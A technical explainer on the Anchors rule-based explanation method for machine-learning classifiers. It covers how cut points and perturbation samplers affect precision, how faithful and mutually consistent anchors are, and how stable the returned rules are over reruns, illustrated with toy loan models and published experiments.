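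Suppose a lender's model approves every applicant who earns more than $40,000 and refuses everyone else. Incomes under D are uniform between 0 and $100,000, and one applicant earns $45,000. The ideal rule for her is "income above $40,000". If the nearest cut point below her income is c, the best available rule is "income above c". Samples with incomes between c and $40,000 are exceptions to this rule, because they satisfy it but the model refuses them.

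| Cut point c | Precision of "income above c" | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 35 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 37 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 44 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

A cut at 37 is close enough for τ = 0.95, but a cut at 35 is not. Quartile cuts fall at 25, 50 and 75, so the best rule for this applicant has a precision of 0.80, even though a single number describes the model completely. For an applicant who earns $60,000, "income above 50" has precision 1. The cut points lower precision only for people in the bin that contains the model's boundary, here those who earn between $25,000 and $50,000. Refused applicants in this bin are affected too. For someone who earns $30,000, the best rule is "income below 50", which also has a precision of 0.80.

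In a model with more features, the search adds conditions to try to recover the precision lost to a badly placed cut. Suppose the lender also approves applicants who earn between $25,000 and $40,000 if their debt is low, and half of all applicants have low debt, whatever their income. With quartile cuts, "income above 25" now has precision 0.90. If the applicant who earns $45,000 has low debt, adding "debt low" raises precision to 1, and the search returns "income above 25 AND debt low" with coverage 0.375. She will conclude that her low debt helped her, although the model would have approved her with any amount of debt. A cut at 40 would have given her the single condition "income above 40", with coverage 0.60.

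If her debt is high, no rule built on the quartile cuts can reach a precision of 0.95. The most specific rule, "income between 25 and 50 AND debt high", has a precision of 0.40, because most people in that bin earn too little. Raising the sample size doesn't help, because the cut points are the obstacle. Cases like hers may explain part of the shortfall in the REASONX experiment, where four of the eight features were continuous. *Interpretable machine learning for finding intermediate-mass black holes* (Pasquato, Trevisan and colleagues, 2023), which explains a classifier of star clusters with six numeric features, also notes that sometimes no anchor meets the set requirements.

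Cut points that follow the data's classes are an obvious remedy. *Improving Anchor-based Explanations* (Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët, 2020) adopted a method that, according to Lopardo and colleagues, learns the fewest intervals needed to separate instances of different classes. These classes should be the predictions of the model being explained, because cuts that follow the true labels can miss the model's boundary. Supporting evidence comes from an experiment in *PARs* (2023) on a related method that explains detected anomalies with rules, where cut points derived from dependencies in the data gave more accurate explanations than ten equal-width bins or ten bins found by clustering. Lopardo and colleagues also point to Minimal Sufficient Rules, a 2022 method by Amoukou and Brunel that handles continuous features without bins.

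Even well-chosen cut points can suit one instance and not another. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) criticizes the common practice of computing bins once and reusing them for every instance in a dataset. A local explanation should be accurate around its own instance, and shared bins may be badly placed there. However, shared bins let two applicants compare their rules directly. With separate bins, one applicant's rule might be "income above 38" and the other's "income above 41", and neither applicant could tell whether the difference came from the model or the binning.

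Feature attributions are also sensitive to bins. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME attributions with and without binning as a preprocessing step. The sizes of the attributions changed a lot, by up to 59 times the sampling noise for one version of SHAP, but the ranking of the features hardly changed and the top three stayed the same. A user who reads only the ranking is therefore fairly safe. A user of anchors has no ranking to rely on, because the cut points are part of the rule.

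### Perturbed samples for tables

The simplest way to perturb a table row is to draw each feature separately from its own column. This keeps the values in each column realistic but ignores how the columns are related, so it can produce a 19-year-old retiree with a doctorate. The training data contains nothing like that record, so the model's prediction for it gives little evidence of how the model behaves on records of real people.

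Impossible records can change a rule's precision considerably. The toy loan model approves high-income applicants who have low debt or own a home. Suppose half of real high-income applicants own a home with a large mortgage, and the other half rent and have low debt. The model approves all of them, so "income high" has precision 1 on real cases. Independent sampling also gives low debt to half of the high-income samples and a home to half, but a quarter get neither. Precision falls to 0.75, and the search adds a condition to exclude those samples, even though they match no real applicants.

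Independent sampling can also overestimate precision. If half of the real high-income applicants have both features and half have neither, the true precision is 0.50, but independent sampling still gives 0.75. With the same column totals, the true precision could be anywhere between 0.50 and 1.

Ribeiro and colleagues reduce this problem by fixing the features in the rule and sampling the rest of the row as a whole from a validation dataset. The sampled values then come from one real person and fit together, but they may still clash with the fixed values. If the rule fixes "husband" and the rest of the row comes from an unmarried woman, the model classifies a row that describes the same person as a husband, female and unmarried.

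This may be why the nine-condition rule lists "husband", "married" and "male" separately. In real census records, nearly every husband is married and male, so adding those two conditions would barely change precision or coverage. In spliced rows, each of the three can vary unless the rule fixes it. The formal definition avoids this problem because it restricts D to whole samples that satisfy the rule. But a sampler that follows the definition strictly needs enough real rows that satisfy the rule. In a dataset of 10,000 people, about ten rows satisfy a rule with coverage 0.001.

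Realistic samples can still come from the wrong population. Pasquato and colleagues trained their classifier on simulated star clusters, then applied it to 161 real clusters in the Milky Way to find ones that might contain a medium-sized black hole. Precision measured on simulated clusters applies to real ones only to the extent that the simulations resemble them, and the researchers warn that the simulated data may contain spurious associations. They therefore flag real clusters that are unlike anything in the training data. A bank has the same problem when it samples from last year's applicants to explain this year's decisions, and it can measure the gap only by checking against held-out data.

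### Perturbed samples for images and text

For images, the features are patches of similar neighboring pixels, called superpixels. A standard segmentation algorithm outlines the patches, so its settings define the features, as cut points do in a table. To perturb an image, Seldon's software can paste another picture over the patches outside the rule, as Ribeiro and colleagues did, or fill each patch with its average color.

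In the 2018 paper, an image classifier labels a photograph "beagle", and the anchor consists of several parts of the dog. The classifier still gives that label, with more than 90% confidence, to altered images that show dogs without legs, dogs underwater or in the sky, and a dog with a human body. The samples show that the classifier doesn't need legs to recognize a beagle. But a precision of 0.95 here means that the label holds for 95% of collages like these, which no camera would produce. Ribeiro and colleagues say that explanations based on such samples can't be compared across images.

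Text allows more choice in how samples are perturbed. The 2018 paper describes replacing words with similar ones, but most users don't get this method. Both Seldon's *AnchorText* and Ribeiro's own code mask words by default, replacing them with "UNK", for "unknown". Lopardo and colleagues found in February 2023 that Ribeiro's code didn't offer the 2018 paper's sampler at all, and that its alternative to masking was BERT, a language model that fills gaps with plausible words.

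In the review "Great food and friendly staff", masking tests whether "great" is enough for a positive label when "friendly" is missing, while replacement tests whether it is enough when another word takes the place of "friendly". Substituting "kind" keeps the evidence for a positive label and raises precision, but substituting "rude" lowers precision. Replacement can pick "rude" because words with opposite meanings often occur in similar contexts and so count as similar. Precision also depends on two settings in Seldon's library, which control how many replacement words to consider and how strongly to favor the closest ones.

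Masking produces sentences that nobody would write, and Lopardo and colleagues warn that these can cause a classifier to make errors. A language model produces more natural text but needs more computation. Seldon's faster option fills all gaps at once, choosing each word independently of the others, so the combinations can be as odd as those from independent sampling in tables. The slower option fills the gaps one by one, taking earlier choices into account.

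### Which words Anchors picks

For masked text, Lopardo and colleagues worked out mathematically which words an anchor contains. They first posted the analysis in 2022 and published it in 2023. It assumes that the search examines every possible rule, and that the classifier represents a text by its word counts and ignores word order. Each count is multiplied by the word's inverse document frequency (IDF), a weight that is larger for words that occur in few documents. If N is the number of documents in the collection and N_j the number that contain word j, the weight is

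$$v_j = \ln\frac{N+1}{N_j+1} + 1$$

"UNK" isn't in the classifier's vocabulary, so masking a word has the same effect as deleting it.

*Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) analyzes a search for the shortest rule with enough precision, rather than the one with the largest coverage. The default text software also works this way, because computing coverage over a collection is slow and the user may not have a collection at hand. Lopardo and Garreau point out that minimizing length is the same as maximizing coverage under masking, where coverage depends only on a rule's length. Over real documents the two aren't equivalent, since a rule with one rare word can apply to fewer texts than a rule with two common ones.

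Simple classifiers, whose reasons are known in advance, show what the shortest rule leaves out. Lopardo and Garreau used one that labels a review positive if it contains either "good" or both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, Anchors returned only "good", which is sufficient but omits the second sufficient reason. It returned the same rule for a classifier that looks only for "good", so one can't tell the two classifiers apart from this explanation. LIME gave weight to all three words, with the largest on "good".

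A stranger effect appears when a word is repeated. Suppose the classifier requires both "very" and "good", and the review contains "very" m times. Anchors masks each occurrence separately, so a sample loses the word completely only if all m copies disappear. The rule "good" by itself therefore has precision

$$\mathrm{prec}(\text{good}) = 1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{m}$$

With four copies this is 0.938, which is below 0.95, so the anchor has to include "very". With five copies it is 0.969, and the anchor no longer includes "very", although the classifier depends on the word as much as before. Lopardo and colleagues confirmed the switch in 100 runs of the default software on each review, with some variation between runs. The switch happens at four copies when τ = 0.90, five when τ = 0.95 and seven when τ = 0.99. LIME isn't affected, because it removes all occurrences of a word together.

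Linear classifiers add up a score for the words in a text and predict "positive" if the total is above zero. Let λ_j be the coefficient of word j, m_j the number of times it occurs in the text, a_j the number of those occurrences that the rule fixes, and λ_0 a constant. Masking keeps each free occurrence with probability 1/2, so the score is a sum of many random terms and roughly follows a normal distribution. Its mean divided by its standard deviation gives the precision:

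$$\mathrm{prec}(A) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \lambda_j v_j (m_j + a_j)}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_j \lambda_j^2 v_j^2 (m_j - a_j)}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fixing one more occurrence of a word raises the mean by λ_j v_j / 2, so the best word to add is the one with the largest product of coefficient and IDF weight. Lopardo and colleagues prove, under mild conditions on λ_0, that a search using this approximation adds words in decreasing order of this product until the rule is precise enough, and never includes a word that counts against the prediction. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) call this property reassuring in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, a shorter account of the same result.

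However, it can reduce coverage. Suppose that, out of 1,000 reviews, 400 contain "good" and 9 contain "superb", and the classifier gives both words the same coefficient. Their IDF weights are about 1.9 and 5.6, so Anchors selects "superb". The rule is as long as one with "good", but it applies to 0.9% of the reviews instead of 40%.

In practice, the software follows the predicted order only loosely. Lopardo and colleagues trained logistic models, a common kind of linear classifier, on three sets of reviews and compared each anchor with the words the theory predicts would come first. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either.

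| Predictions included | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| all positive predictions | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| only those with model probability below 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

When the classifier is very confident, many short rules are precise enough, and the software picks one of them more or less at random. When the decision is close, fewer rules are precise enough, so the software's choice matches the theory better. In the theory, words the classifier ignores never appear in the best anchor, but Lopardo and colleagues found that this doesn't hold for the default software.

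For neural networks, there are experiments but no proof. Around a single text, a network behaves roughly like a linear classifier whose coefficients are the network's partial derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes with each word's input value. In tests on networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers, the average overlap between the anchor and the words ranked using these derivatives was between 0.45 and 0.76, and was usually higher for less confident predictions. Someone with access to the network's internals could therefore approximate an anchor much faster than by sampling.

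All of these networks took weighted word counts as input. A modern language model takes a sequence of words as input, and the placeholder itself may affect its output. For such a model, masking a word is therefore not the same as deleting it, and Anchors may pick words in a different order.

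## Checking whether a rule is faithful to the model

A certified anchor has passed a test on samples from D, which may not resemble the records the model handles in use. A user can therefore also test the rule on held-out data by running the model on the records that satisfy the rule. The rule's held-out precision is the share of these records for which the model's label matches the one in the rule.

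The count, like precision under D, doesn't depend on the true labels, so a bank can run the check on this month's applications, years before it knows who will repay.

### Few records satisfy a narrow rule

Say a bank has 2,000 held-out applications and wants to check a rule with coverage 0.01. About 20 applications satisfy the rule, and the model agrees with it on all 20. The observed precision is 1, but luck could explain that. A rule with true precision p gets n matches out of n with probability pⁿ, so the lowest precision that the bank can't rule out at 95% confidence is

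$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

For n = 20 this is 0.86. A rule that is wrong about one applicant in ten would still match all 20 records about 12% of the time.

| Coverage of the rule | Held-out records that satisfy it | Lower bound if all match | Lower bound if one doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 400 | 0.993 | 0.988 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.970 | 0.953 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 0.861 | 0.784 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 0.224 | 0.025 |

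To confirm a precision of 0.95 at this confidence, the bank needs 59 records that satisfy the rule with no mismatches, 93 with one mismatch, or 124 with two. At coverage 0.01, even the best case takes about 5,900 held-out applications. The search also needs at least 59 samples to certify a rule, but it can generate as many as required, whereas the bank can't produce more applicants. For a rule like the nine-condition census rule, there may be no held-out record that satisfies it.

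The check works well for broad rules but badly for narrow ones, which are often the rules near a decision boundary that most need checking. Pooling many rules gets around the shortage of records, but it shows only how faithful the method's rules are on average, and any single rule can be much worse.

### The 2018 experiment with simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues ran a pooled check of this kind on three datasets: census incomes, re-arrests of released prisoners, and loans from the website Lending Club. For each dataset they trained a logistic regression, an ensemble of 400 boosted trees and a small neural network. They trained the models on one part of the data, explained predictions for a second part, and used the third, the test set, only for evaluation. The replacement values for D also came from the second part.

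A simulated user received one explanation and used it to predict the model's labels on the test set. With an anchor, the user predicted a label for every record that satisfied the rule and skipped the rest. LIME doesn't specify which records its explanation covers, so the researchers simulated two kinds of LIME user. One applied the linear formula to every record. The other predicted only when the formula gave a probability above a cutoff, which the researchers tuned for each dataset and model so that the average precision matched that of the anchors.

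| Dataset and model | Anchor precision | Precision of LIME applied everywhere | Anchor coverage | Coverage of LIME with tuned cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, logistic regression | 95.6% | 81.0% | 10.7% | 21.6% |
| Census, boosted trees | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| Census, neural network | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| Re-arrest, logistic regression | 95.8% | 76.6% | 6.8% | 17.3% |
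| Re-arrest, boosted trees | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| Re-arrest, neural network | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Loans, logistic regression | 99.7% | 80.2% | 28.6% | 12.2% |
| Loans, boosted trees | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |
| Loans, neural network | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

Anchors are much more precise than LIME, but the comparison is uneven because they cover far fewer records. A LIME user makes a prediction for every record and is right 66% to 81% of the time, while an anchor user makes predictions for only 1.1% to 28.6% of records. The comparison using the tuned cutoff is fairer, and in it LIME covers more records than anchors in five of the nine rows.

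However, nobody could use LIME that way in practice, because the researchers used the test set to choose the cutoffs. The right values ranged from 67% to 91% and often differed widely between models on the same data. The researchers also tried limiting LIME to records close to the instance, which did worse. The advantage of anchors is that the user knows when to stop applying them, though they don't clearly describe more of the model than LIME does.

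Two of the anchor averages, 94.8% and 93.4%, are below the 95% threshold. This doesn't contradict the statistical guarantee, which covers precision under D, not on the test set. The small share of rules that the guarantee allows to fail can't be the main reason for the low averages. If 5% of the rules failed and the others all had a precision of exactly 0.95, the failing rules would need an average precision of about 0.63 to bring the overall average down to 93.4%, and the search would almost never certify a rule that poor.

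The change of population is a more likely cause. The search tests a rule by putting the rule's values into other people's rows, whereas the test records belong to people who really have those values and who may differ from everyone else in other ways too. The shortfall is at most 1.6 percentage points, so for these datasets precision under D was a decent guide to average precision on real records, even though some of the samples were unrealistic.

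One anchor covers only a small part of a model's behavior, so Ribeiro and colleagues also measured what a user could predict with several anchors. They chose the anchors greedily, starting with the one that covered the most validation records and then repeatedly adding the one that covered the most remaining records. For the boosted trees on the re-arrest data, a random anchor covered 4.8% of the test set on average, while ten well-chosen anchors could cover around half of it.

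### Checking every possible input

Held-out records can reveal exceptions to a rule, but they can't show that it has none. Someone who has access to the model's internals can sometimes settle this by logic. The standard to check against is the abductive explanation, which Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, define as a set of features that guarantees the prediction (a sufficient reason) and has no feature to spare. For a rule A, the guarantee is

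$$A(z) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; f(z) = f(x) \quad \text{for every possible input } z$$

D doesn't appear in this formula, so a single exception breaks the guarantee, however rare it is. In the toy loan model, "income high AND debt low" is an abductive explanation of the approval. The full rule has no exceptions either, but it includes home ownership, which isn't needed.

A logic solver can check the guarantee. This is a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true and, if there are none, proves it. The formula describes an exception: an input that satisfies the rule and gets a different label. The toy model approves when "income ∧ (debt ∨ owner)" is true, where "debt" stands for low debt. An exception to the rule "income high" is therefore a solution of

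$$\text{income} \land \lnot\big(\text{income} \land (\text{debt} \lor \text{owner})\big)$$

The solver finds one, the applicant with high income, high debt and no home. For the rule "income high AND debt low" the formula becomes

$$\text{income} \land \text{debt} \land \lnot\big(\text{income} \land (\text{debt} \lor \text{owner})\big)$$

which has no solution, so the rule has no exceptions.

Model counting can show how common exceptions are, not just that one exists. It counts all the solutions of a formula. (Logicians call a solution a "model", which is unrelated to the classifier.) Four inputs satisfy "income high" and one of them is an exception, so the rule's precision under a uniform D is 3/4, with no sampling error. In 2019, Ignatiev, Narodytska, Marques-Silva and colleagues tested anchors with both logic solvers and model counting.

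These checks require the user to write the whole model as a formula. This is straightforward for a decision tree, but it gives up the main convenience of anchors, which is that they need only the model's predictions. The computation can also become infeasible for a large model.

Solvers also treat every combination of values as possible unless someone rules it out. Siala and colleagues give the example of a person who has no job but has a salary above $50,000. A user can add constraints to exclude such cases, but has to think of the cases first. Without these constraints, the solver may reject a rule because of an applicant who couldn't exist.

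An anchor with τ = 0.95 allows exceptions, so finding one doesn't invalidate the anchor, though it does show that a user who read the rule as "always" was wrong. Model counting is a more relevant test, but the precision it gives still depends on the distribution used for the count.

One could avoid this issue by insisting on rules without exceptions. Mullins (2023), in *The Shape of Explanations*, finds that such rules exist for practically every input if the inputs with each label form a region with an interior, apart from a negligible set of edge cases such as points on the decision boundary. A linear classifier meets this condition, and so does a majority vote of classifiers that each meet it, such as a random forest. A classifier that gives one label to rational numbers and another to irrational ones does not, because every interval contains both. Mullins conjectures that all classifiers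 in real use meet the condition.

A rule without exceptions may still cover almost nothing, and Mullins leaves open how to build a minimum coverage into his theory. Suppose a lender approves an applicant if income plus savings exceeds $100,000, and both amounts are independent and uniform between $0 and $100,000. For someone well above the line, the broadest rule without exceptions is "income above $50,000 AND savings above $50,000", with coverage 0.25. Lowering both cutoffs to $40,600 increases the coverage to 0.35 and lowers the precision to 0.95. The exceptions are all people whose income and savings are both just above the cutoffs.

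### When two anchors contradict each other

By symmetry, the same lender's refusals have the anchor "income below 59.4 AND savings below 59.4", also with precision 0.95. An applicant with an income of 45 and savings of 50 satisfies both this rule and the approval rule above. The two rules predict opposite labels for her, and the approval rule is wrong because her total is only 95. The rules conflict for everyone whose income and savings both lie between 40.6 and 59.4, which is 3.5% of applicants. Both rules are valid anchors, and 3.5% is the largest overlap that two such rules with this precision and coverage can have.

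Looking for contradictions between rules takes little work because it requires only the rules. When two rules contradict each other for a given applicant, one query to the model shows which is wrong. This check can reveal errors, but it can't show that a rule is faithful, because two rules that never overlap may still cover many cases where the model disagrees with them.

Ribeiro and colleagues considered contradictions unlikely because anchors have high precision and their procedure for choosing a set of anchors favors rules that overlap little. Siala and colleagues tested this by repeating the 2018 set-up on the same three datasets with four kinds of model. They generated an anchor for every record in the validation data, then used a solver to find pairs of anchors that predict different labels and can both apply to the same input. They found such pairs in all twelve combinations of dataset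 and model. The table gives them as a percentage of all pairs with different predictions.

| Dataset | Boosted trees | Random forest | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-arrest | 0.31% | 0.25% | 7.81% | 0.52% |
| Loans | 2.47% | 1.18% | 9.38% | 1.07% |
| Census | 4.03% | 3.27% | 7.86% | 3.61% |

Because there are so many pairs, even a small percentage can mean many conflicts. For the neural network on census data, 3.61% is 3,212 pairs among 597 rules, so the average rule conflicts with about eleven others. For the random forest on the re-arrest data, the average rule conflicts with fewer than one. Anchors still conflict much less often than some rules that people use as models in their own right. When Siala and colleagues ran the same check on rule sets learned with Orange, a widely used data-mining program, about half of the pairs with different predictions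 overlapped.

This doesn't quite refute the 2018 claim by Ribeiro and colleagues, which was about how likely a given test record is to satisfy two conflicting anchors. The solver looks for any combination of values that satisfies both rules, and it finds one unless the rules have incompatible conditions on the same feature. Two of the census anchors in the 2018 paper can't conflict, because one requires "never married" and the other "married". But a rule that requires only "never married" and a rule that requires only "more than 45 working hours" always overlap, whether or not anyone in the data fits both. The constraints that Siala and colleagues added kept each feature consistent with itself, so a husband recorded as female would presumably still count. Their result shows that conflicts are possible for every model they tried, but it is still unknown how many people these conflicts affect.

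It is also unclear why logistic regression has the most conflicts on all three datasets. Siala and colleagues observe that the models that predict best tend to have the fewest conflicts, and suggest that the quality of anchors depends on that of the model. The loan data don't fit this explanation well, because logistic regression was almost as accurate on test data as the random forest (83.5% against 83.6%) but had eight times the percentage of conflicts.

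Broader rules may be part of the answer, since large boxes overlap more easily than small ones. In the 2018 experiment, the anchors for logistic regression had the highest coverage on every dataset. But on the loan data, coverage for the boosted trees was only 0.2 percentage points lower, so coverage can't be the full explanation either.

### Repairing contradictions

Bobek and Mozolewski (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*, count contradictions between rules only where there are data, to avoid what they call phantom conflicts in empty regions. They look at each instance's nearest neighbors in the dataset. Two rules contradict each other if they predict different classes and at least 1% of the neighbors that satisfy either rule satisfy both. Each contradiction adds to a score, which is higher when the rules share more neighbors and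 use the same features.

Their repair narrows a rule that is too general. They take the records in the overlap, find the single feature and cut point that best separate the conflicting predictions, and add that cut to the rule as a new condition. They keep the original rule if the instance being explained doesn't satisfy the narrower one.

For the lender with the income and savings limit, adding "income above 50" to the approval rule reduces its overlap with the refusal rule from 3.5% to 1.8% of applicants. Coverage falls from 0.35 to 0.30, and precision rises from 0.95 to about 0.985. A different condition might not have raised precision, so anyone who repairs an anchor this way should estimate its precision again.

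Across six benchmark datasets, the repair reduced the contradiction score by an average of 10.58%, with reductions ranging from 5.68% to 13.47%, so most of the contradiction remained. All the rules came from LUX, a tool that fits a small decision tree around each instance. The same figure may not apply to anchors, because the anchor search already selects rules for high precision.

Bobek and Mozolewski also report that the repair preserved "fidelity", with an average change of +0.12%. But they measured F1, an accuracy score that compares the rules' predictions with the true labels. A rule therefore loses points for reproducing one of the model's mistakes and can gain them by departing from the model. The result shows that the repaired rules predict the outcomes about as well as before, but not whether they still agree with the model, which is what fidelity means everywhere else in this area.

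The difference matters most in their industrial example, a classifier that recognizes the operating state of a coal-cutting machine. They added rules written by experts and protected them, so that only the rules extracted from the classifier could change. The contradiction score fell by 69% and F1 rose by 15%. This works well for producing a good set of rules about the machine, but it is risky when the aim is to understand the classifier. If the classifier has learned something the experts would reject, the conflict with the expert rule is evidence of that, and the repair removes it.

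### A fidelity comparison on text

The word "fidelity" causes a similar problem in *Explainable AI for Text Classification* (2024), where Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues conclude that feature-based explanations are more faithful than rule-based ones. They trained a classifier on IMDB movie reviews, half of them positive and half negative, and compared several explanation methods. They measured fidelity as the share of predictions on which a simpler stand-in model agrees with the classifier, and did so only for global explanations, where one stand-in covers all reviews.

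| Stand-in model | Type | Agreement with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | feature-based | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Naive Bayes | feature-based | 0.86 to 0.90 |
| Decision tree | rule-based | 0.76 to 0.88 |
| BRCG (a short list of Boolean rules) | rule-based | 0.55 to 0.63 |

This comparison includes neither Anchors nor LIME. The ranking also depends partly on the choice of classifier, a support vector machine with a linear kernel. Logistic regression, the best stand-in, had the same form as the model it was approximating, since both add up a weight for each word. The ranking could easily be different for a classifier that depends on combinations of words.

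The study also includes a more worrying result for anchors. Across 50 reviews, the average "correctness" of the anchor rules rose from 0.54 with a vocabulary of 10 words to 0.65 with 10,000. Cesarini and colleagues don't specify whether "correct" means agreement with the classifier or with the true label. If it means agreement with the classifier on the reviews that a rule covers, then 0.65 is a held-out precision, far below 0.95.

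The other reading, in which the rule matches the true label 65% of the time, barely helps. The classifier is right about 86% of reviews. If that also holds for the reviews the rule covers, the rule can agree with the classifier on at most about 79% of them.

This result would fit with how the text samplers work. Masking never adds a negative word to a review, so a rule such as "great → positive" can reach a precision of 0.95 on the samples even though many other reviews that contain "great" are negative. The result comes from only 50 rules and a loosely defined measure, so it is only weak evidence that the good agreement between D and real records in the 2018 table experiment may not carry over to text. Anyone who wants to apply a text anchor to new documents should check it on real ones first.

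### What a faithful rule reveals about the rest of the model

Even with a rule that passes these checks, a user may know very little about the model. Günther and colleagues formalize this problem. They start from a class of models that the user considers possible, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. The prediction for one instance rules out the models in the class that would have predicted something else. An explanation is useful only if it rules out more of them.

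The toy loan model has eight possible applicants, so 2⁸ = 256 models are possible before the user sees any decisions. Seeing one approval leaves 128. The exception-free rule "income high AND debt low" then fixes the decision for one more applicant, which leaves 64. If the user instead learns that "income high" has a precision of exactly 3/4, then exactly one of the three other high-income applicants must be refused, which leaves 48.

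With continuous features, there are infinitely many possible models both before and after the explanation, so counting doesn't work. Günther and colleagues use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\right]$$

To compute the Rademacher complexity of a class of functions, one draws n random inputs, labels each +1 or −1 by coin toss, and finds the function in the class that best matches those labels. The complexity is the average match over many draws. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if the class of models compatible with both the prediction and the explanation has strictly lower complexity than the class compatible with the prediction alone.

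For anchors, the result depends on whether the rule has exceptions. If the model could be a decision tree of any depth, an anchor with precision below 1 is not informative. A tree of unlimited depth can put each of the n inputs in its own tiny box and give that box any label. The boxes can be so small that they hardly affect the rule's precision, and a slight adjustment elsewhere in the tree restores it exactly. So some tree fits whatever labels the coin tosses produce and still has the same anchor with the same precision.

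A rule with precision 1 excludes such trees, because every input that satisfies it must get the same label. Limiting the depth also excludes them, because a shallow tree doesn't have enough leaves to isolate every input. Günther and colleagues prove that anchors are informative for shallow trees.

A 95% anchor still tells a user something about the model. If an applicant is drawn at random from D and satisfies the rule, the model gives the predicted label with probability 0.95, no matter how complicated the model is. The theorem is consistent with this. Rademacher complexity is calculated by choosing the best-fitting function after the inputs are known, so it describes a worst case in which the exceptions fall exactly on the people the user cares about.

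This concern may be too pessimistic for an ordinary user, but it is realistic for an auditor, because a company that knows which cases the auditor will examine could arrange its exceptions around them. Günther and colleagues, who have this kind of use in mind, doubt that current local explanations would satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation.

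They suggest that developers supply more than the explanation itself, such as a verified limit on the model's complexity. An auditor who knows that a lender's model is a tree of depth five can learn something from an anchor with 95% precision. An auditor who knows only that the model is a tree would need an anchor without exceptions. Confirming that there are none requires an exact check, because no number of matching samples can prove that a precision is 1.

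## Measuring whether reruns give the same rule

A rule can pass every fidelity check and still be only one of several the search could have returned. In the toy loan model, one run may return a rule about the applicant's debts and the next a rule about her house. A single explanation doesn't show whether another run would return a different rule, so the only way to find out is to run the search again.

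### The rerun procedure

The test keeps everything fixed except the random numbers:

1. Fix the model, the instance, all the settings, and the reference data, meaning the records that supply the bins and the replacement values.
2. Run the search R times, each time with a different random seed (the number from which a program generates its random choices).
3. Save every rule with its estimated precision and coverage.
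4. Compare each rule with every other one. Ten runs give 45 pairs.
5. Repeat this for many instances, because some have only one possible anchor and others have dozens.

Using the same seed would make the runs identical, but this would only hide the instability, because an analyst using a different seed could still get a different rule.

The perturbed samples change from run to run, and they affect which candidate looks best and whether it passes the precision test. The coverage samples may change too, and they can decide between anchors of nearly equal coverage. The bins stay the same unless the reference data change. If each run draws a new subset of the data, the cut points move, and "income above 40" may become "income above 41". An analyst who wants to test the search alone should compute the bins once and reuse them. The analyst should also clear MAnchors' memory before each run, since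 its rules depend on what it explained earlier. If the model itself is random, like a language model that samples its answers, the analyst has to turn off that randomness or the labels will vary.

If the search returns an alternative rule in one run out of ten, ten runs will miss it about 35% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to get that risk below 5%. That many runs can take a long time. *Interpretable Regional Descriptors* (2023), a benchmark of methods that explain a prediction with a box around the instance, needed 63 hours of computation to generate its boxes once and another 316 hours for five repetitions. Yu and colleagues measured 513 seconds for one sentiment explanation with Llama 3, so ten runs on a single text would take almost an hour and a half.

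### Four ways to compare the rules

According to a catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, only nondeterministic methods need a rerun test. The catalogue describes two such tests, one that counts identical explanations and one that computes how similar the explanations are. For rules, these tests give four useful measures.

**Share of identical rules.** If rule i comes up in n_i of the R runs, the share of pairs that match exactly is

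$$\frac{\sum_i n_i (n_i - 1)}{R(R-1)}$$

The share of rerun pairs that return identical rules estimates the probability that two reruns agree. This measure is easy to understand but very strict. Two rules that differ only in a cut point, such as 40 versus 41, count as a complete mismatch.

**The number of distinct rules** across reruns doesn't show how often each rule occurs. Suppose 50 runs produce seven distinct rules. Two runs agree 77% of the time if one rule comes up 44 times and the other six once each, but only 13% of the time if all seven come up about equally often. The count also tends to grow with the number of runs, so it is hard to interpret unless both numbers are reported.

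**Overlap of conditions.** The Jaccard index, which Lopardo and colleagues used to compare sets of words, can also compare the sets of conditions in two rules A and B:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The average over all pairs measures syntactic stability, meaning similarity in how the rules are written. Unlike the two counts, it reflects partial agreement. Some researchers compare only the features in the rules and ignore the cut points, which gives higher values. The formula gives 0/0 for two empty rules, so their similarity has to be set by convention, and the sensible value is 1.

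**Overlap of the records covered.** Applying the same formula to the records that satisfy each rule, instead of to the conditions, measures semantic stability, or how far the rules apply to the same cases. *Interpretable Regional Descriptors* scores a method on each instance by the lowest overlap between the original box and any of its five reruns, because an average could hide one bad rerun among four good ones.

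Record overlap depends on the choice of records. It is hard to estimate for narrow rules because few records satisfy them, so adding or removing a few can change the result a lot. It also ignores the rules' wording, which is all that most users see.

### Reruns on the toy loan model

At τ = 0.95, the applicant with high income, low debt and a home has two equally good anchors, "income high AND debt low" and "income high AND owner". Suppose the search returns each of them half the time. Two reruns then give the same rule with probability

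$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

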